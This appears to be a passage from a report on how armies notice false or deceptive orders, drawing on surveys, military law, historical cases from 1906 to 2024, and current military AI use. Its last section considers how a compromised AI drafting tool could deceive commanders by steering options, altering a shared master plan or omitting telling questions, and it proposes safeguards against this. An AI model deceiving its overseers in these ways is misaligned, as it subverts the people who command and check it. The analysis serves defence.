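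The usual measure of obedience also doesn't separate people who question an order before obeying from those who obey without question. Milgram's experiments counted participants as obedient if they went on to 450 volts, even if they protested and asked questions along the way. Questioning is the response that would help a force most, because a question to the right person can expose a false order even if the subordinate who asks it would have obeyed in the end.

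## Surveys: what soldiers say about unlawful orders and about the command they receive

Unlike Milgram's volunteers, soldiers have a legal duty to refuse certain orders. In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 818 active-duty American troops about this duty. Its researchers described the results in *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), published in The Conversation. The article doesn't explain how the lab recruited respondents, which makes it hard to tell how well they represent the force. Troops who worry about unlawful orders may be more eager to answer questions about them.

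### Four in five

Only 9% of the troops said they would "obey any order". Another 9% didn't know and 2% had no comment, and the remaining 80% are the headline's four in five. According to OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025), the survey asked which of several prohibited acts would be so obviously unlawful that respondents would have no choice but to disobey. The headline figure therefore seems to include everyone who would refuse at least one order. Far fewer selected any particular act: 45% chose shooting unarmed civilians, 43% starving a civilian population and 37% torturing prisoners. Some respondents probably selected only a few examples, so the 55% who didn't choose shooting unarmed civilians would not necessarily obey an order to do it.

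The troops also described unlawful orders in their own words. Harming civilians was the most common example, given by 26%. A further 15% gave other answers, including torturing prisoners and harming US troops. A false order may well get US troops killed, but so may a genuine order to attack, and the recipient can tell them apart only by knowing what the losses are meant to achieve.

The wording and order of the questions strongly affected the answers. When the survey began with an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69% of respondents said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. Reminding troops that shooting civilians violates international law also raised their willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. Armies could presumably prompt soldiers to think about an order's purpose just as easily, though a different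 answer on a questionnaire may not mean different behaviour in combat.

Another survey in the same month found much lower compliance. The lab and the polling company YouGov asked 750 veterans and serving personnel about an order for the nuclear bombing of a city. 44% said they would comply, 42% said they would refuse and 14% chose "other", according to UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority*. Excluding the "other" group, 51% would comply, still well below 69%. Veterans no longer have to obey orders, which may explain part of the difference.

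Some of the people who chose "other" said their response would depend on whether they trusted the president's motives. Many would ask for clarification or protest up the chain of command. These respondents come closest to what a force needs to resist false orders, because they want to know an order's purpose before deciding how to respond. A survey that recorded only obedience and refusal would not identify them.

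An experiment with US service members found them divided over whether to follow anti-democratic orders from a president (Oberfield 2026, *Military Personnel, Order Following, and Anti-Democratic Leadership*). A message supporting democracy from a bipartisan Congress made them more willing to disobey unlawful orders, but one from military leaders had no effect. If the same holds for false orders, a general's warning about them may achieve less than intended. The result may not carry over, because Congress has a constitutional role in checking a president but no comparable role when a company commander doubts a message from battalion.

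The German Marshall Fund's *Survey*, published in October 2026, covered 2,800 Americans, half of them veterans. It found that 76% thought it appropriate for a senior military leader to refuse an order the leader knew was unlawful. This shows what Americans expect of senior leaders, which may differ from what serving soldiers would do.

Respondents to these surveys also learn what is wrong with the order, such as that the target is a civilian city or that the leader knows the order is unlawful. A deceiver would conceal the equivalent fact. Researchers could come closer to testing how soldiers respond to false orders by describing the demolition of the bridge, telling only half the respondents what the bridge is for, and asking everyone what they would do next. They should include genuine orders too, or respondents could do well by querying every order.

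Even when people know an order is wrong, their predictions of what they would do are weak evidence of how they would act. In UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*, Charli Carpenter, who directs the Massachusetts lab, calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would actually disobey. Most of the nurses asked about Hofling's telephone order also predicted that they would refuse it. Soldiers may hide their views as well. A survey of 1,470 students at US service academies in 2019 and 2020 included a list experiment, which lets people agree with a sensitive statement without revealing that they did. Asked this way, many cadets supported following civilian orders even when the orders conflicted with democratic traditions.

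Real cases, such as the soldiers' conduct in Seoul in December 2024, are better evidence than survey answers. The Conversation describes research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied troops who had disobeyed illegal orders and found that even indirect disobedience made it easier for others to follow suit. The survey's respondents suggested several indirect methods, including asking questions and "becoming violently ill". Questions are much more useful against a false order, because feigning illness gives headquarters no reason to look at the order.

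### Clearly unlawful orders

American law requires soldiers to refuse an order only if it is clearly illegal or they know it is illegal, according to Just Security's *Unlawful Orders and Killing Shipwrecked Boat Strike Survivors*. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. A soldier who commits a crime under orders can use the orders as a defence unless he knew they were unlawful, or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A US military appeals court applied this test to Lieutenant William Calley, who had claimed he was following orders when he murdered villagers at My Lai in Vietnam.

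Under the same manual, subordinates don't have to screen orders for "questionable points of legality" and may presume that orders are lawful unless they have specific knowledge to the contrary. A German court took a similar view in 1921, when it convicted submariners of firing on the lifeboats of a hospital ship, the *Llandovery Castle*. The court held that subordinates could normally count on an order being legal, but not when everybody knew the act was against the law. The judge advocate at a British trial over a similar killing in the Second World War remarked that no soldier can carry a library of international law with him.

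The presumption is fair to soldiers, but it also covers most false orders, including the one to blow up the bridge. If an enemy operator sent that order, he had no authority to give the company commander orders, but she can't use that fact until she finds out who he is.

A handbook for US naval forces advises personnel to ask questions through appropriate channels and to consult the command's legal adviser about the law of armed conflict. A legal adviser could tell the company commander whether the law allows her to destroy the bridge, but probably couldn't tell her whether brigade still needs it.

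### A purpose test in German law

German law comes closer to a purpose check. The Soldiers Act (*Gesetz über die Rechtsstellung der Soldaten*, Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1956) allows superiors to give orders only for official purposes. In the version in force in 2013, soldiers had to carry out orders completely, conscientiously and without delay, but were not disobedient if they ignored an order that violated human dignity or had no official purpose. They had to refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime. American law also requires an order to relate to military duty, but the German act explicitly exempts soldiers from obeying an order that has no official purpose.

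In principle, this allows the company commander to ignore the corrupt major if he orders the demolition to help the enemy, because he isn't acting for an official purpose. But she would be taking a considerable risk. A soldier who wrongly believes that an order has no official purpose escapes responsibility only if he couldn't have avoided the mistake and couldn't reasonably have been expected to challenge the order by legal means. A company commander who could have telephoned but didn't might struggle to show this, and disobedience can carry up to three years in prison.

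German soldiers also don't have to investigate whether an order that appears official really is. The Bundeswehr's *Befehl und Gehorsam*, a set of training slides from an air force school for non-commissioned officers, gives cleaning the boss's private car as an example of an order with no official purpose. A soldier can easily see that the car is private, but the major would make his order look official.

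This rule depends on why the superior gave the order, so it would be even harder to apply to an AI system that drafts orders. If a battalion commander adopts an AI's draft in good faith, his purpose is official even if the system's isn't. The company commander would then presumably have to obey, although the order is false in the sense that matters for the brigade's tanks.

Another German rule could help her more. A subordinate who receives an order that contradicts an earlier one must tell the superior who gave the later order. Because the demolition order carries the battalion commander's name, the company commander would have to tell him that it conflicts with her mission. Obeying the rule means querying the order, so she doesn't have to accuse anyone. She must obey the later order if he confirms it, so the rule fails when somebody has already deceived him.

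### Many lawful pieces

The gap in the law widens when a deceiver splits a harmful operation across many orders. *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas, 2026) describes a similar gap in American doctrine, which tells officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but gives no comparable rule for lawful orders that do cumulative damage. Shulkitas is concerned with elected leaders who weaken constitutional institutions step by step. An individual officer often sees only a fragment of such a process. Shulkitas compares it to a welder laying seams in a warship's hull, whose purpose becomes clear only when the ship is complete.

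Shulkitas doesn't want officers to refuse such orders, because that would put their judgement above the elected government's. He proposes "deliberative friction", in which an officer with a credible concern writes to the commander and copies an inspector general, an official who investigates complaints. The commander still decides whether to carry out the order. If several officers each report part of the information, someone with a wider view may be able to put it together.

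The proposal would work better against slow deceptions than fast ones. A written concern about the bridge would arrive long after the explosion. But if an AI system spent months sending small, plausible orders to dozens of units, records kept outside its control could show a pattern that no company commander could see.

Officers would also have to be willing to write. Shulkitas notes that US law already protects lawful communications with Congress and inspectors general. But a legal right to object is of limited use to officers who expect that objecting will end their careers. *When Military Leaders Fear Speaking Up, Everyone Is at Risk* (Baumgartner, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that military leaders need to be able to challenge questionable orders without fearing retaliation.

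### Mission command in the manual, detailed command in the motor pool

Since the law leaves recipients to judge most false orders for themselves, it matters whether armies that profess mission command explain their purposes and welcome questions. Senior American officers have admitted that the US Army often doesn't. In 2017 General Mark Milley, then its chief of staff, told the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the Army was too centralised, bureaucratic and risk-averse, and that it preached mission command without necessarily practising it day to day.

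In 2002, Leonard Wong of the Army War College found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2015, he and Stephen Gerras described officers who routinely reported that they had met requirements when they hadn't. The figures are old and concern life in garrison, where some central control is sensible. But captains who routinely sign off on instructions they have no time to carry out don't practise asking what an instruction is for.

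Many of the intent statements Klein collected apparently did not state a purpose, which suggests that the problem extends to field training. Armies and commanders can therefore use the vocabulary of mission command while giving subordinates little to compare a false order with.

Other NATO armies may have the same problem. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011) describes gaps between doctrine and practice in the American, British and Israeli armies. Germany expects orders to include their aim whenever possible. Yet the Bundeswehr slides informally define an order as soldier A telling soldier B what to do, and add that B should do it as well and as quickly as possible. They also tell every soldier to judge independently whether an order is binding. One short lesson on the law of obedience can't show how German units behave, but it does show that the Bundeswehr teaches both prompt obedience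 and independent judgement.

Researchers could measure how command works in practice by asking soldiers whether they feel free to use their initiative, but the answers would need careful interpretation. A lieutenant might say yes because she can choose how to run a rifle range, even if nobody has told her what her battalion is trying to achieve. Another might know the purpose but still feel unable to question a colonel. To help assess susceptibility to false orders, they would have to ask separately whether subordinates know the purpose, whether they may change the method, and what happened the last time somebody queried an order.

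Using national doctrine in place of such measurements could hide a real difference between the styles. Suppose, as in the Bayes example, that units practising mission command notice 60% of false orders and units practising detailed command notice 15%. Suppose also that 40% of units practise mission command in an army with mission-command doctrine, compared with 10% in an army with detailed-command doctrine. The first army would notice 33% of false orders (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 15%) and the second 19.5% (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 15%). Comparing the armies by doctrine would therefore give a ratio of about 1.7 to 1, although the ratio between the styles is 4 to 1.

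The mixture may also create a weakness of its own. A captain whose manuals encourage initiative but whose superiors rarely explain themselves is allowed to act on their purpose but has to guess what it is. She won't find it odd when a false order arrives without a reason. If a deceiver does supply one, she may welcome the order because it looks like the mission orders her manuals describe and she rarely receives.

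## Case reports: how false or disputed orders were obeyed, questioned or stopped

Real cases show what soldiers do when nobody tells them that something is wrong with an order. In each of five well-documented cases between 1906 and 2024, somebody moved troops by impersonating an officer, by claiming authority that others later disputed, or by hiding what the orders were for. Germans received the orders in four of the five, so the cases are mainly evidence about the German military tradition.

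### A second voice on the radio

Until the summer of 1943, German night fighters flew under close control from the ground. Each patrolled a box of sky, and a controller tracked the fighter and a bomber on radar, telling the pilot where to turn until he could see the bomber. In July the British began dropping strips of metal foil, which filled the radar screens with false echoes, and the Germans had to loosen their control. In the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), Jack Furner, a wartime navigator, describes a change from "rigid close control to a much greater degree of freelancing". Some pilots now waited above the target for the bombers to arrive, a tactic that gave them more freedom and responsibility, according to the Australian War Memorial's *The battle of Berlin*. Controllers broadcast a running commentary on where the bombers were and seemed to be heading, and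 pilots used it to hunt for them.

By October the pilots had something close to a mission order, because they knew the purpose and largely chose their own method. But a pilot couldn't see bombers 100 miles away at night, so he still relied on the commentary for his facts.

The British exploited this in Operation Corona. On the night of 22 October 1943, as 569 bombers headed for Kassel, a German speaker in England began talking over the controllers' commentary. According to Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*, a listening station noted the frequency the Germans were using, and transmitters at Rugby and Leafield broadcast on it with enough power to sound like the pilots' own controllers. Austin, in *Operation Corona*, credits the operation largely to German Jews who had fled to Britain and spoke without a foreign accent. They could word an order almost as well as an insider because they also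 had the right code words and procedures, which the British had pieced together over three years of eavesdropping, according to the Government of Canada's official history, *The Bomber War*.

The German controller noticed immediately, because he could hear the intruder. He lost his temper and swore, and the voice from England remarked, "The Englishman is now swearing." He replied, "It is not the Englishman who is swearing, it is me." He also warned his crews to beware of another voice, but the warning was of limited use because they heard two German speakers, each calling the other English, and, like the lieutenant in Lamport and colleagues' paper, couldn't tell who was lying.

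Knowing the purpose didn't help the pilots either. The false voice named Frankfurt, about 90 miles south of Kassel, as the target. If the bombers had been heading there, the pilots' commanders would have wanted them to go there too. Checking an order against its purpose can't expose a false statement about where the enemy is unless the recipient has another way to find out.

The Germans had other ways to find the bombers. Some fighters shadowed them across Europe, and others carried receivers that picked up the bombers' radar. Once bombs began to fall on Kassel, the controllers gave accurate and unequivocal reports. They had directed 193 fighters there by the end of the night, and the British lost 43 bombers, or 7.6% of the force. *Now It Can Be Told!* (The War Illustrated, 1946), which retells an account by the Air Ministry's signals directorate, describes "chaos" in the German defences,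 but the losses fit the official history's more sober version better. False radio broadcasts also failed to protect a raid on Berlin in January 1944. A German radar ship had plotted the bombers when they were still 160 km out over the North Sea, and 35 of them didn't return.

Corona may have worked better when the false order was routine. On 17 November 1943, 83 bombers attacked Ludwigshafen and only one failed to return. An RAF campaign report reproduced by Back to Normandy attributes this to misleading instructions from England, which led most of the German fighters to land early. Pilots are routinely ordered to land because of fog, low fuel or the end of a raid, so such an order can seem plausible even while bombers are overhead. Once a pilot has landed 100 miles away, he also can't see the burning city that would show him the raid is still going on.

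The loss of only one bomber is weak evidence, however. According to the same report, few German fighters intercepted a much larger force on its way to Berlin the following night, so fighters could miss a raid for several reasons. The historian Alfred Price, who also contributed to *Journal 28*, makes a related point about British jamming of German navigation beams in 1940 and 1941. He says that analysts of electronic warfare have to explain why something didn't happen, and that jamming may be only a minor cause.

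Genuine controllers could mislead pilots just as badly. About three weeks before the Kassel raid, the British bombed Bochum in the Ruhr while a controller at Stade insisted that the target was Bremen, 120 miles away. He could point to flares and anti-aircraft fire over Bremen as evidence. A colleague further west tried to correct him but knew only that the target was not Bremen, and the Stade controller overruled him. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, concluded that German pilots would obey "the controller giving the most convincing narrative".

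R.V. Jones, the scientist behind Jones' dilemma, noticed that such a mistake could reinforce itself. A controller guesses the target and sends his fighters to a nearby beacon. Listening posts on the ground hear the fighters and report aircraft. He takes these for British bombers and becomes surer of his guess. A deceiver's first order could produce supporting evidence in the same way, since the troops who obey it generate reports that seem to fit his story. But Jones didn't think confusion alone explained the low British losses over Bochum. The bombers had also finished in under half an hour, before the Germans could recover.

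As a simple check on the source of orders, the Germans replaced their male controllers with women. Austin reports that the British responded by using German-speaking members of the Women's Auxiliary Air Force. This kind of check is unlikely to last long because the enemy can copy what it relies on.

The British also hoped that Corona would damage the trust between pilots and controllers, which would have helped the British even on nights when nobody obeyed the false orders. A later trick with decoy aircraft shows how such distrust can harm a defender. In August 1944 British aircraft feigned a raid on Kiel, and the night fighters took off to meet them. The next night the real bombers took much the same route to Bremen, and the defenders ignored them because they believed it was another trick.

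### The captain of Köpenick

On 16 October 1906 Wilhelm Voigt, a 57-year-old shoemaker with a long prison record, put on a second-hand captain's uniform and stopped a few soldiers on a Berlin street. He told them to follow him and sent their sergeant away. He collected several more men at a shooting range and took them all by train to Köpenick, then a separate town. They occupied the town hall there, and Voigt arrested the mayor and the treasurer for supposed irregularities in the accounts. He ordered the soldiers to take the prisoners to a guardhouse in Berlin and left with about 4,000 marks.

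Voigt's soldiers evidently did not share the latitude that German officers had enjoyed since 1888. They knew almost nothing about the purpose of their errand and followed a stranger because of his uniform. The officers' latitude may even have helped Voigt, because a captain with an unexplained task looks less odd in an army that expects officers to act independently.

The soldiers obeyed Voigt because of his uniform, despite some clues that he was an impostor. He was old for a captain and didn't belong to their regiment, but the sergeant, who was best placed to question him, had gone. Voigt also had the post office hold up calls to Berlin, so the town's officials couldn't easily check with anyone. By most accounts, the mayor asked to see a warrant and gave in when Voigt pointed to the soldiers' bayonets.

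The fraud came apart when the prisoners reached the guardhouse, where nobody was expecting them. Police arrested Voigt ten days later.

This case shows that an army can give its officers considerable freedom while its privates have no practical way to question an officer. But it happened on one afternoon in peacetime, and newspapers and playwrights have reworked the story ever since, so we can't tell from it how often Prussian soldiers would have obeyed an impostor.

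### A lieutenant colonel moves two armies

The officers directing the German armies in 1914 had far more latitude than Voigt's grenadiers. One of the war's most disputed orders reached them in the middle of the First Battle of the Marne. Helmuth von Moltke, nephew of the Moltke who had promoted mission command, was running the campaign from Luxembourg, far behind the front. He had largely lost touch with the First and Second Armies on his right wing. A gap of about 30 miles had opened between the two armies, and British troops were moving into it.

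On 8 September Moltke sent Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, the head of his intelligence section, to visit the armies by car. Nobody wrote down his instructions. Hentsch later maintained that he had full powers to order a retreat if he found it necessary. Other officers at headquarters remembered that he could only coordinate a retreat if one had already begun.

That evening Hentsch discussed the danger with General Karl von Bülow, commander of the Second Army, who decided the next morning to withdraw. Around midday Hentsch reached the First Army and told its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, that it had to retreat too. Kuhl objected that the First Army was winning on its own front. By Kuhl's account, Hentsch replied that he had full powers from the high command, and Kuhl gave way. The First Army's commander, Alexander von Kluck, took no part in the conversation but accepted its outcome.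 Both armies fell back towards the Aisne, ending Germany's hope of a quick victory in France.

A lieutenant colonel had no authority of his own over an army, so Kuhl was responding to the authority of the man who had sent the lieutenant colonel. Kuhl couldn't quickly confirm what that man had said, because communications with Luxembourg were slow and unreliable. He could judge whether the order made sense, and it did, because the Second Army really was retreating and the enemy might cut off the First Army if it stayed where it was.

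Kuhl couldn't see how much Hentsch had contributed to the situation. Hentsch had given Bülow a gloomy picture of the First Army, then did the same for Kuhl about the Second. Each headquarters depended heavily on Hentsch for its view of the other, and the Second Army's decision to retreat became his best argument that the First Army should retreat too.

None of this shows that Hentsch was a deceiver. A German military inquiry in 1917 found that he hadn't exceeded his authority, and historians still disagree about whether the retreat was necessary. Much of the testimony against him comes from generals who had lost a battle and could blame it on Hentsch, who died in 1918. But if he had been working for the French, Kuhl would have had hardly any better way of finding out. A short written order from Moltke stating the limits of Hentsch's powers would have let Kuhl check whether Hentsch was exceeding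 them.

### Valkyrie and Major Remer

On 20 July 1944 a group of German officers tried to kill Hitler and take over the state using Operation Valkyrie, an emergency plan he had approved. The plan was for the Replacement Army, which trained and supplied troops inside Germany, to put down an uprising, for example by the millions of foreign forced labourers. General Friedrich Olbricht, Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg and their allies had adapted it to seize Berlin, disarm the SS and arrest the Nazi leadership.

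Few of the officers who received the orders knew about the plot. Valkyrie was a set of prepared instructions for units to carry out quickly when they received a code word, which puts it near the detailed end of the spectrum. The plotters also supplied a purpose by announcing in their messages that Hitler was dead and that a clique of party leaders far from the front was trying to seize power. Troops who believed this would carry out the coup thinking they were stopping one.

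The first person to check was General Friedrich Fromm, the commander of the Replacement Army. When Olbricht told him that Hitler was dead and asked him to issue the orders, Fromm telephoned Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, where Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel told him that Hitler was alive. Fromm refused to cooperate, so the plotters locked him up and sent out orders in his name. Any recipient who called Fromm's office to confirm the orders would have reached the plotters who had written them.

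Major Otto Ernst Remer commanded the guard battalion in Berlin. His superior, General Paul von Hase, was in the plot and ordered him to seal off the government quarter, and Remer obeyed. The doubts came mainly from a lieutenant, Hans Hagen, who thought he had seen a retired field marshal driving through Berlin in full uniform and suspected a military coup. Hagen had almost certainly misidentified the man, although a coup was in fact under way. He went to Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, who sent for Remer.

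Goebbels telephoned Hitler in East Prussia and handed Remer the receiver. Remer had met Hitler when he received a medal, and recognised his voice. Hitler told him to crush the revolt, and Remer turned his battalion against the people who had given him orders that afternoon. His soldiers obeyed him both times. The coup had failed by midnight.

Remer's check worked because he could speak directly to Hitler, whose reported death had justified the order, on a telephone line the plotters didn't control. If they had cut off Goebbels's telephone, or if Remer had never heard Hitler speak in person, the check might have failed. Remer's recollections need caution. After the war he became a far-right politician, and in 1952 a court in Brunswick convicted him of defaming the plotters. He had strong reasons to claim that he had doubted the order from the start, but his battalion had already begun to seal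 off the quarter when he spoke to Hitler.

Other headquarters received the same orders and reacted differently. In Vienna, officers who knew nothing of the plot detained party and SS leaders, then released them after hearing from Hitler's headquarters. Commanders in several other districts waited or telephoned East Prussia before acting. The plotters' messages went out slowly, and some arrived only after German radio had announced that Hitler had survived. These headquarters belonged to the same army and had roughly the same style of command, so command style can't explain much of the difference in their reactions. Whether the plotters' orders or the news of Hitler's survival reached them first probably explains more.

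The successful checks kept Hitler in power, and the regime executed nearly 5,000 people afterwards. Resistance to false orders protects whoever the recipients regard as their lawful commander, even a terrible one.

### Soldiers at the National Assembly

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution required him to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demanded it, so the outcome depended on whether enough members could get into the chamber and vote.

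Strictly speaking, this order was genuine, because the commander whose name it carried intended it. But the troops knew little about its purpose. Some special forces soldiers later said they had expected something to do with North Korea. Others were told to secure or seal off the building, which sounds like ordinary guard duty. Control from above was extremely tight. Yoon telephoned generals directly, and they telephoned colonels at the scene.

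The first delay came from an air traffic rule. Special forces helicopters needed permission to enter the restricted airspace over central Seoul, which the Capital Defense Command controlled. Its operations chief, Colonel Kim Moon-sang, asked what the flight was for, got no satisfactory answer and withheld permission several times. This delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes, until army headquarters approved the flight. Kim didn't need to know what Yoon was planning, because his routine required a reason for the flight and the request came without one. The case supports the defenders of detailed command, who argue that strict procedure makes an irregular order stand out.

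Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, testified that Yoon telephoned him shortly after midnight and told him to break down the door and bring out the people inside. Yoon's side argued that the order referred to military personnel, not lawmakers. The Korean words for the two sound alike. The Constitutional Court rejected this explanation in April 2025, when it removed Yoon from office.

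Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, commander of the Capital Defense Command's 1st Security Group, told the Constitutional Court in February 2025 that his superior, Lieutenant General Lee Jin-woo, had ordered him to enter the Assembly and pull lawmakers out. Cho testified that he told Lee his unit couldn't do this alone and asked him to talk to the special forces. Lee later changed the task to supporting the special forces from outside. Cho also told the troops following his unit not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. A special forces battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, testified that he received a similar order and didn't pass it on to his men.

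Neither officer needed a statement of intent to see that the order was wrong, because few orders are more clearly unlawful than one to drag elected members out of a legislature. Cho's first response was to raise a practical difficulty and ask his superior to consult somebody else, not to refuse. This used up time without a confrontation. Time mattered a great deal, because the members voted at about 1 a.m., roughly half an hour after the orders to remove them. All 190 members present voted to end martial law, and the troops began to withdraw.

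Officers who testify after a failed coup have strong reasons to describe themselves as reluctant, and several accounts conflict over who passed on which order. Whether troops crossed a bridge is easier to verify than what their commander was thinking. Civilians were also an obstacle, as Assembly staff built barricades and crowds blocked vehicles outside. The Constitutional Court credited both the citizens' resistance and the passive way soldiers and police carried out their tasks. In February 2026 a Seoul court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

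### The five cases side by side

| Case | What recipients knew of the purpose | Control | Who noticed, and how | Could recipients check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corona, 1943 (false source) | They knew it well: shoot down bombers | Loose on method, but pilots depended on one commentary for facts | The controller, who heard a rival voice | Not by voice; other aircraft and the bombing itself showed the true target | Failed at Kassel; may have worked at Ludwigshafen |
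| Köpenick, 1906 (false source) | Almost nothing | Tight for privates | The guardhouse, when unexpected prisoners arrived | Hardly; Voigt sent the sergeant away and held up calls | Succeeded for an afternoon |
| Marne, 1914 (disputed authority) | They knew it well | Loose | Kuhl objected, because his army was winning | Not quickly with Moltke; the neighbouring army's retreat was real | Two armies retreated |
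| Valkyrie in Berlin, 1944 (hidden purpose) | A false story about a party coup | Tight, with prepared orders | Fromm, by telephone; Hagen, from a mistaken sighting | Yes, on lines the plotters didn't control | Remer obeyed, then changed sides |
| Seoul, 2024 (hidden purpose, but the commander intended it) | Little until the order to remove lawmakers | Very tight, by telephone | Kim, from a missing reason; Cho, from the order's content | Yes, against airspace rules and the law | Officers delayed, and the members voted |

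The control column doesn't predict the results. Recipients under tight control obeyed Voigt without question but slowed down Yoon, and commanders with wide latitude carried out an order on Hentsch's word. The column on checking fits the results better. When recipients had a source of information that the order's author didn't control, they or their superiors usually found the problem within hours. Without one, even an experienced chief of staff could only object and then comply.

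This pattern comes from five cases that historians remember because they are dramatic, and some of the classifications are debatable. Someone who gave more weight to the pilots' dependence on the commentary than to their freedom to hunt could reasonably classify Corona as tight control. Seoul and the Marne, strictly speaking, did not involve false orders.

### The false orders nobody found

A deception that nobody ever notices leaves no case to study. Suppose an army practising mission command and an army practising detailed command each receive 200 false orders, and that the first notices 60% of them and the second 15%, the rates assumed in the Bayes example. Suppose also that every false order an army notices enters the historical record, but only one in ten of the rest comes to light, perhaps through a deceiver's memoirs.

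| | Mission command | Detailed command |
|---|---|---|
| False orders noticed at the time | 120 | 30 |
| False orders missed | 80 | 170 |
| Missed ones that come to light later | 8 | 17 |
| Cases a historian can find | 128 | 47 |
| Share of those cases that the army noticed | 94% | 64% |

The first army is four times as good at noticing false orders, but in the historian's files it looks only about one and a half times as good. It also seems to have suffered nearly three times as many deceptions, although both armies received the same number. Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't correct either error.

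Cases known from the deceiver's own records avoid part of this problem. British records would mention Corona even if no German had noticed it. But people who ran an operation tend to remember it as a success, as the Air Ministry's account of Kassel shows, and a deceiver whose method still works has good reason to keep its records secret.

Command style also varies along with other factors that affect the outcome. In 1906 Prussian officers had latitude that privates lacked, so the effects of rank and command style are hard to separate. Communications differed as well. Kuhl had a poor link to his high command, Remer had a working telephone, and the officers in Seoul carried mobile phones while television showed the whole country what was happening. Loyalty also varied, and Remer was a committed supporter of Hitler, who had given him a medal. If Hase had given the same order to a major who wanted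 Hitler gone, hearing Hitler on the telephone might only have convinced that major that the plotters needed more time.

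## Military AI in use: who writes the order and who writes the intent

Every deceiver in those cases was human. The harm an AI system could do inside a headquarters depends on whether people let it write orders, statements of intent, or only the analysis behind them.

### Office work, intelligence and targets

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI service, had more than 2 million users in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Much of what soldiers do with such tools is office work. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes leaders using chatbots to help write evaluations, awards, counselling statements and memos. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Air Force Personnel Center) describes GenAI.mil's version of ChatGPT as a tool for unclassified documents, including planning and logistics papers. *U.S. Army’s 1st Armored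 Division expands artificial intelligence use* (Chomsky) reports that the 1st Armored Division's staff use AI daily in personnel, logistics and operations work. The Pentagon has also placed technical experts in operational units to spread the service, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026).

"Planning" and "operations" could include draft orders. But armies usually classify orders for real operations, which should keep most of them off an unclassified chatbot. An early critic also complained in DefenseScoop that GenAI.mil couldn't connect to mission-planning software. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) sees little sign of an automation revolution among Pentagon staff officers.

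Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is closer to the fighting, combines intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, after the United States went to war with Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO bought its own version in 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations, and listed planning among its uses.

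In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the system doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

The systems in daily use seem to produce mostly documents, analysis and options, while people decide what to order. But a list of options can still steer a commander. If an AI system offered the battalion commander three good ways to defend the river and no way to cross it, he could choose freely among them and still do what a deceiver wanted.

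### Orders drafted in training

The clearest example of AI writing whole orders is still the brigade exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Lajeunesse and colleagues served on the staff. The brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. The software drafted the orders from the officers' spoken plan, wrote timelines, and kept the documents consistent as the plan changed.

The officers made the main decisions themselves. They worked out the possible courses of action by hand, standing at a map with the commander. They didn't use AI to determine the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. AI wrote much of the order at Fort Polk, but people wrote the intent. In the staff college exercise where an AI system played the corps headquarters, it also wrote the intent, but only for students.

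Even at Fort Polk, AI had some influence on what the brigade commander knew before he wrote his intent. When division's order arrived, the staff put it through a tool that listed the brigade's tasks, constraints and deadlines. Officers checked the list, but omissions from a summary are harder to notice than errors in it. The commander could guard against this by reading division's short statement of intent in the original.

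Lajeunesse and colleagues also want each headquarters to have a "single source of truth", with version control and a named person who validates each type of document. This would stop units from working with different versions of a plan, which is a common and dangerous honest mistake. But it would also help an insider who can change the master copy, because everyone would consult the same altered text. Units should therefore keep the copies they received, and the headquarters should keep a record of changes that the drafting tool can't edit.

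Two of the brigade's other practices could help expose a false order. The executive officer had an AI tool write awkward questions for a planning meeting, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early. He could also have asked which tasks in the draft didn't serve the brigade's purpose. A compromised tool might omit the most revealing question, so people would have to write some themselves. Lajeunesse and colleagues also recommend rehearsing without AI in case the network fails, and a staff that can still write an order by hand can also switch off a tool it suspects.

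Other trials have gone further and let AI propose the plan. In a 2025 experiment at Nellis Air Force Base, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and evaluators rated 48% of theirs viable. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) adds that the vendor had cleaned the data beforehand, that the trial lasted only two weeks, and that one operator called the results an "80 percent solution".

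"Viable" here meant roughly that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the available forces. A plan to blow up the bridge could meet that standard, because the company has the explosives and the time. The 97% is therefore little evidence that a plan serves the commander's purpose, although it would be natural for him to trust such a planner more in general.

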